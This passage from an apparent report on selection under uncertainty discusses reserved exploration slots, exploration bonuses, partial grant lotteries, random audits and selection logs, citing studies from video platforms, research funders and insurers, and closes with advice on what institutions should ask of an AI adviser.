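(These figures assume that results arrive at once, that the funder gives up on unfamiliar projects if they lose the comparison, and that it soon corrects itself if they win by luck.)

Even at one award a year, the test is worthwhile if the funder thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the true rate is 40% rather than 20%. But the test would take 20 years at that pace, so a funder due to close in 20 years would have no time to use the result.

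Funders can also shorten the test by sharing it. If five funders each reserve one award a year and pool the results, they reach 20 awards in four years, and each risks only 0.4 of a success. This partly addresses the worry that rivals will copy what an explorer learns, because everyone who benefits also contributes. Public funders usually want others to use their findings, so they could agree to this fairly easily. Film studios and drug companies have more to lose by sharing, and free-riding remains a reason for them to explore too little.

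### When results take a decade

If projects take ten years to prove themselves, the funder with one reserved award a year won't have its 20 results until year 30, so it needs an interim measure. Trattner and LaRosa propose limited preparation grants for worthwhile questions that can't yet support a competitive application. Funders would judge these grants by how much uncertainty they resolve.

Suppose a preparation grant costs a tenth as much as a full award and ends after a year with a milestone. Projects that would eventually succeed reach the milestone 80% of the time, and the others reach it 30% of the time. A type of project with a 40% success rate will then reach it 50% of the time, and a type with a 20% success rate 40% of the time. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, so the funder needs about five times as many projects to be equally sure of the difference. But it can make ten preparation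 grants for the price of one award, so it would have its 100 results after about 11 years instead of 30.

An interim measure is useful only if it also predicts success for unfamiliar projects. Early citations would be a poor choice, because citations to novel papers tend to come late.

The funder must also decide which unfamiliar questions to support. Trattner and LaRosa point to the James Lind Alliance, which brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose the unanswered health questions that matter most. A group like this can identify important questions that are not yet ready for research and that a model trained on past awards would tend to score poorly.

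### Reserved slots on a video platform

The best measurements of the effects of reserving places come from recommendation systems, which get results within days. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested the practice on a short-form video platform with billions of users. They compared a version of the system that filled every slot with the videos it predicted viewers would like most with one that reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos.

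An ordinary A/B test divides only the users. Both groups share the same videos, so a video that one group discovers also becomes more popular with the other. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well. A video was no longer eligible for a reserved slot once it had received a set number of positive responses, and the researchers counted only the responses after that.

Over three months, reserved slots increased the number of videos that reached 10,000, 1 million or 10 million positive responses by about 50%. The increase was similar at every level, so the slots helped the system find future hits as well as modest successes. In the short-term results, the gap between the versions with and without reserved slots kept widening, because people whose videos got a chance went on to make more that did well.

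The benefit to viewers is less direct. In a separate four-week experiment, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. They inferred that a larger choice of discoverable videos would raise satisfaction, but warned that this may not hold outside the range they tested. A six-week test of a different exploring system, which used a form of Thompson sampling, found a steady increase in satisfied daily users.

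*PIE* (2023) reports a four-week test on Facebook Watch that measured the effect of showing people exploratory videos separately from the effect of learning from their responses. Strong connections between viewers and video creators rose by 3.5% when the system did both. Doing only one had little or no effect. An institution that fills the places it reserves for exploration but never uses the results in later decisions may likewise miss most of the benefit.

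Su and colleagues note that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find a neutral or negative effect. A manager who relied on such a test would probably switch exploration off, and so would one judged on this year's hits. By the model's estimate, the funder's reserved award leads to 0.1 fewer successes a year, while luck alone typically moves the annual total up or down by about 1.4. The loss would be too small to see in the annual figures, but everyone could see the reserved project fail, which it would do at least 60% of the time. A separate exploration budget helps if the institution judges whoever runs it on whether the tests were informative and finished on time.

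These results may not carry over fully to other institutions. A viewer can skip a dull video in a second, and the platform has millions more chances to learn that day. A studio that reserves one of its twelve films for exploration takes a much larger risk and learns much more slowly.

### Bonuses and weighted draws

Losses from an exploration bonus are harder to control than losses from reserved places. In the hiring study by Li and colleagues, the bonus lowered the hiring yield by an estimated five percentage points, and a larger bonus could have lowered it further. An institution can limit the loss by using the bonus only to decide who gets the reserved places.

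The bonus also depends on a sensible measure of uncertainty. A model's uncertainty about an application may be high because the application describes a new method or because it makes no sense. It is therefore worth having a person check for a minimum level of quality, as long as the check doesn't require applications to resemble earlier ones.

In hiring, the law limits what a bonus may depend on. U.S. federal law, for example, generally forbids employers to prefer an applicant because of race or sex, even to learn more about a group. Li and colleagues' bonus still broadened the pool of interviewees when it ignored race, ethnicity and gender. Employers could start from a bonus like that, but they would need legal advice, because a rule that ignores these characteristics can still affect groups differently.

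An exploration bonus makes sense when a drug company chooses which targets to study and which compounds to test in the laboratory. To protect patients, the company should not let the bonus offset evidence that a compound may be harmful, and an unfamiliar compound must meet the same safety standard as any other before a trial in people. This can make exploration slower and more expensive, because a compound unlike any the company has tested before may need more safety work.

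Institutions can also explore by choosing candidates at random, with better odds for higher scorers. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studied this for insurers, who learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. In its simulation, two characteristics of a claim each added to the risk of fraud with a true weight of 1, and the model started with guesses of 2 and 1 for those weights.

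When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted risk, it always picked one with both characteristics at their maximum. The insurer could learn from these claims that the sum of the weights was 2 instead of 3, but not how to divide it. Its starting guesses would lead it to about 1.5 and 0.5, and a thousand investigations didn't correct this. When the insurer drew claims in proportion to their predicted risk, the claims varied and the estimates approached the true weights.

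Revelas and colleagues could only conjecture the general conditions under which this works. They did not test it on real claims, which would require a sample of claims that an insurer had chosen at random to investigate. They also did not weigh what insurers would lose, which can be a lot. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, and the model gives one claim a 50% chance of being fraudulent and the others 5% each. Investigating the riskiest claim finds fraud 50% of the time, but drawing a claim at random, with probability proportional to its risk, finds it only 29% of the time. If the insurer used the draw for one investigation in ten and chose the riskiest claim for the rest, it would find fraud 48% of the time overall.

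### Who can win a partial lottery?

A partial lottery screens candidates for quality and then picks at random among some of those that remain. *Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) argues for one because reviewers can't accurately rank the best proposals. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025), New Zealand's Health Research Council started using one in 2013, the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019, and many other funders have since joined them.

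A lottery helps exploration only if unfamiliar proposals can enter it. Suppose the funder receives 90 familiar proposals and 10 unfamiliar ones, and the model gives every unfamiliar proposal a 20% chance of success. If the cutoff for entry is 25%, the lottery will never pick an unfamiliar proposal. If the cutoff is 15%, it will pick about one a year, the same number as a single reserved place, but it will also give the other nine awards to familiar proposals at random. If the model can rank familiar proposals better than chance, the lottery will fund weaker ones on average than a reserved place would, without testing any more unfamiliar projects.

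In a scheme run by the UK's Natural Environment Research Council, a panel sorted applications into three bands. It funded the top band automatically, drew lots in the middle band and rejected the rest (UKRI, 2025). A separate analysis by UKRI (2025) found some evidence that the scheme was less biased than those it replaced, but the difference was small and depended heavily on the outcome of the draw. The lottery could not correct bias in how the panel assigned applications to bands.

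Other funders have seen larger changes in who applies and wins. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications for its small grants rose by about 70% after it introduced a lottery. About 60% of applicants pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage increased their share of awards from 11% to 17% and their share of applications from 13% to 19%. Most of the change in awards therefore came from who applied, which suggests that a lottery can encourage people to apply who otherwise wouldn't. At the Volkswagen Foundation, women's share of approved proposals rose from one in six to one in four, in line with their share of applicants.

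A German foundation for higher education went further and put the lottery before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied the results in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. In 2024, applicants sent in 6,033 short outlines. The foundation drew 500 at random, invited full proposals for those, and funded 152 after review. Nearly every idea, however unusual, had about a 9% chance of reaching a reviewer, and the foundation discarded the rest without judging them.

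Women received 38% of awards before the lottery and about 47% in the two years with it. This is weak evidence about lotteries in general, because the comparison is with a single earlier round that was first come, first served. The evidence on cost is more useful. Luebber and colleagues estimated from self-reported hours that applicants, reviewers and staff spent time worth €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. The saving comes from holding the draw early, so lotteries after review may not save much. The Research on Research Institute's *What do research funders think about experimenting with grant allocation?* notes that partial randomisation doesn't necessarily save applicants or reviewers any time.

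These evaluations mainly concern who gets funded and what the process costs, and the British Academy acknowledges that it needs more time to understand the research outcomes. The UK Metascience Unit ran its own trials and simulations, then judged in *A year in metascience (2025)* that the evidence was too weak to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool. Judging by Salmon's explainer, none of the eight changes to grant assessment that UKRI announced in September 2026 is a lottery. There is good reason to believe that lotteries can broaden the pool of applicants, but much less reason to believe that funders have learned from them which unusual research succeeds.

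### Unfairness to the candidate passed over

Some applicants strongly dislike lotteries. Davies and Ingram (2025), in *Sceptics and champions*, describe a small trial at the University of Leeds, in which six applications went into a draw for one award. One applicant was frustrated that a proposal with a lower score than theirs could win. Another asked which AI model did the randomising and how biased it might be. (The organisers had used a short script to put six numbers in random order.)

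In the German survey, applicants split almost evenly between preferring the lottery and preferring conventional review, but only 35% thought the lottery was fairer. However, the head of the British Academy said rejected applicants accepted its decisions more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that fairness often requires a lottery. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have a *claim* to something scarce because of need or merit. If two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%, their claims are nearly equal. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, while a weighted lottery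 gives both a chance.

The argument is much weaker when the difference is large. Jain and colleagues adapt an objection by the philosopher Brad Hooker: if two patients' chances of survival were 99% and 1%, it would be very unfair for the second patient to win the draw. They therefore suggest selecting the strongest candidates outright and drawing lots only near the cut-off. They also reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court should judge each defendant on the facts of the case.

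Researchers used Swiss records of unemployed people to test how much accuracy is lost when some places on support programmes are given by lottery. There were enough places for a quarter of the people, and the aim was to reach those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When all the places went to the people the models ranked highest, 63.3% of recipients met that description. When half went to the top scorers and the rest were drawn by lot among people near the cut-off, the share fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

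The loss was so small because the models could hardly distinguish between people near the cut-off. An institution may learn little from a lottery among these people about unfamiliar candidates, who often score well below the cut-off. Such a lottery could still help when many institutions share a model. In a simulation by Jain and colleagues, partial lotteries that lowered each decision-maker's expected success by about 2% reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%.

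### Why use chance at all?

Goldberg and colleagues raise a different objection to lotteries. They prove that if a funder knows exactly how review scores relate to quality, some fixed choice of proposals will do at least as well on average as a lottery. Their proof covers a single round and leaves out anything the funder might learn for the next one. But a funder can also learn without a lottery, by deciding in advance to reserve a place for the strongest unfamiliar proposal.

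They think lotteries make more sense when a funder can't put probabilities on its uncertainty. Each proposal then gets a range of plausible quality, such as from its lowest to its highest review score. If one proposal's range is 8 to 9 and another's is 5 to 6, the first is clearly better, but a simple lottery among proposals that pass a threshold of 5 may fund the second and reject the first. Goldberg and colleagues designed a method called MERIT that never rejects a proposal while funding one that is clearly worse. It sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximize the number of top proposals selected in the worst case the ranges allow.

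A funder that selects proposals by chance, and knows the odds it gave each one, can also use the winners' results to estimate how the whole group would have done.

### Auditing the rejected and keeping a log

In a *random audit*, the institution picks a few rejected candidates by chance and accepts them anyway. The results show how often the model rejects candidates who would have succeeded. Unlike a reserved place, an audit can uncover mistakes nobody suspected, because the institution doesn't have to decide in advance which kinds of candidate to test.

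Funding rejected proposals at random is a slow way to learn about any one kind. If a funder rejects 80 familiar and 10 unfamiliar proposals a year and funds one of the 90 at random, it will fund an unfamiliar proposal about once every nine years, and would need about 180 years to fund twenty. Small audits can also be falsely reassuring. If the funder audited 20 rejected proposals and none succeeded, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Institutions that make thousands of cheap decisions, such as lenders or insurers, can audit enough of them to avoid both problems. A funder should probably audit unfamiliar proposals at a higher rate than familiar ones.

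*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes something like an unplanned audit in the United States. A stimulus law let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that fell below its usual line, as well as 458 that met it. Researchers later found no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars. That doesn't prove the groups were equally good, and the 165 were not a random sample of the rejected proposals, but it suggests that there was worthwhile research just below the line.

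A cheaper kind of audit sends some rejected proposals to full review without promising to fund them. The "la Caixa" Foundation's 2022 trial did this for every proposal its models flagged. Such an audit can show whether a model agrees with reviewers, but not whether both are wrong.

An institution learns more from any of these measures if it keeps a *selection log*. For every candidate, selected or not, the log should record the features given to the model, the score, the model version, the chance of selection, the decision and any later outcome. The institution can then reweight its results using known chances of selection instead of estimated ones. It can also estimate how a new model would have performed before adopting it, as long as the candidates the new model would select had some chance of selection under the old rules.

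The log costs little compared with a failed project, but it holds personal information about people the institution rejected, so the institution has to protect it and delete it when the law requires. The log must also record each application's chance of selection accurately. At Leeds, the organisers planned to repeat the draw if it happened to favour a privileged group. They had a good reason, but such a rule changes everyone's chances, so a log that recorded one in six for each application would have been slightly wrong.

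The three-band lottery creates another difficulty, because a tiny change in score can move a candidate from no chance to a substantial one. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found in real review data that changing one review by one point could shift a candidate's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs. Their alternative makes the chance rise steadily with the score. With two places for four candidates, for example, the rule might be

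chance = 2 × score − 0.6,

with any result below 0 counting as 0 and any result above 1 counting as 1. Candidates who score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 would have chances of 0, 20%, 80% and 100%. These add up to two places, and the chances go straight into the log. The candidate with no chance remains invisible, so a funder that wants to learn about low scorers needs to set a minimum chance above zero.

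### Several models, or one stubborn reviewer

An institution can also preserve some variety by using several models or reviewers who disagree. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of each model on different halves of the Swiss data. They gave a place to everyone all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter, then drew lots for the remaining places among people only some versions ranked there. With one type of model, this lottery decided about a third of the places and lowered the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for an equally large lottery near the cut-off.

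Disagreement among the 11 versions identifies candidates whose ranking depends on accidents of the training data. But all 11 learned from the same records, so if those records contained no successful unfamiliar projects, every version would probably reject unfamiliar projects. Models from different companies may also share mistakes, so an institution should measure how often the models disagree about unusual candidates before paying for several.

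A *golden ticket* lets one human reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used golden tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Supporters hope that a lone enthusiast sees something in the proposal that the average score doesn't reflect.

Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected. Rejected papers can still collect citations, so most of their outcomes were visible. Wang compared ways of choosing extra papers to accept, equal to 10% of the number accepted each year. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores worked best. Those papers had an average citation percentile 7.75 points higher than papers with one unusually keen reviewer, which did about as well as papers picked at random.

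This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that a lone supporter is right. It is weaker evidence about real golden tickets, because Wang had to infer enthusiasm from scores, and a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully. The comparison also used average citations, so it doesn't show whether lone supporters are better at finding rare hits. Runners-up are probably the better choice for a funder that wants a few more good projects, but they may be less useful to one that mainly wants to learn, since they are likely to resemble the projects it already funds.

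Adding reviewers makes scores more reliable. The UK Metascience Unit found that a measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. This reduces the role of luck, but luck also gets some exploratory work funded. If reviewers share a dislike of unfamiliar work, nine of them will reject it more consistently than three. A funder that makes its reviews more reliable therefore has more reason to reserve places for such work.

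### What to ask of an AI adviser

An institution that relies on an AI adviser should ask it to state its uncertainty as well as its best estimate. In the funder's case, "30% for familiar projects and 20% for unfamiliar ones" omits the most important difference between them. If the funder starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, its records support a range of about 25% to 36% for familiar projects and 6% to 58% for unfamiliar ones. The adviser should also give the number of past cases behind each estimate, which the funder can check against its own records.

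The adviser should list the most informative bets separately from the candidates it expects to do best. Managers can then decide how many places to reserve for these bets, without a hidden bonus for exploration changing the main ranking. For each bet, the adviser should state the institution's expected loss, when the result is due, and which later decision it could change. Bets with no plausible result that would change a decision should be left off the list. Someone should also check how closely the bets resemble past selections, because language models have tended to choose familiar candidates even after giving reasons to explore.

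Finally, the institution should keep its own log of the candidates the adviser rejected, along with the instructions it gave the adviser and the adviser's reasons. When the developer releases a new model, the institution can run the old rejections through it, leaving out information that postdates the original decisions, and see which candidates the new model would choose. Those candidates are natural choices for the next reserved places, if they are still available.
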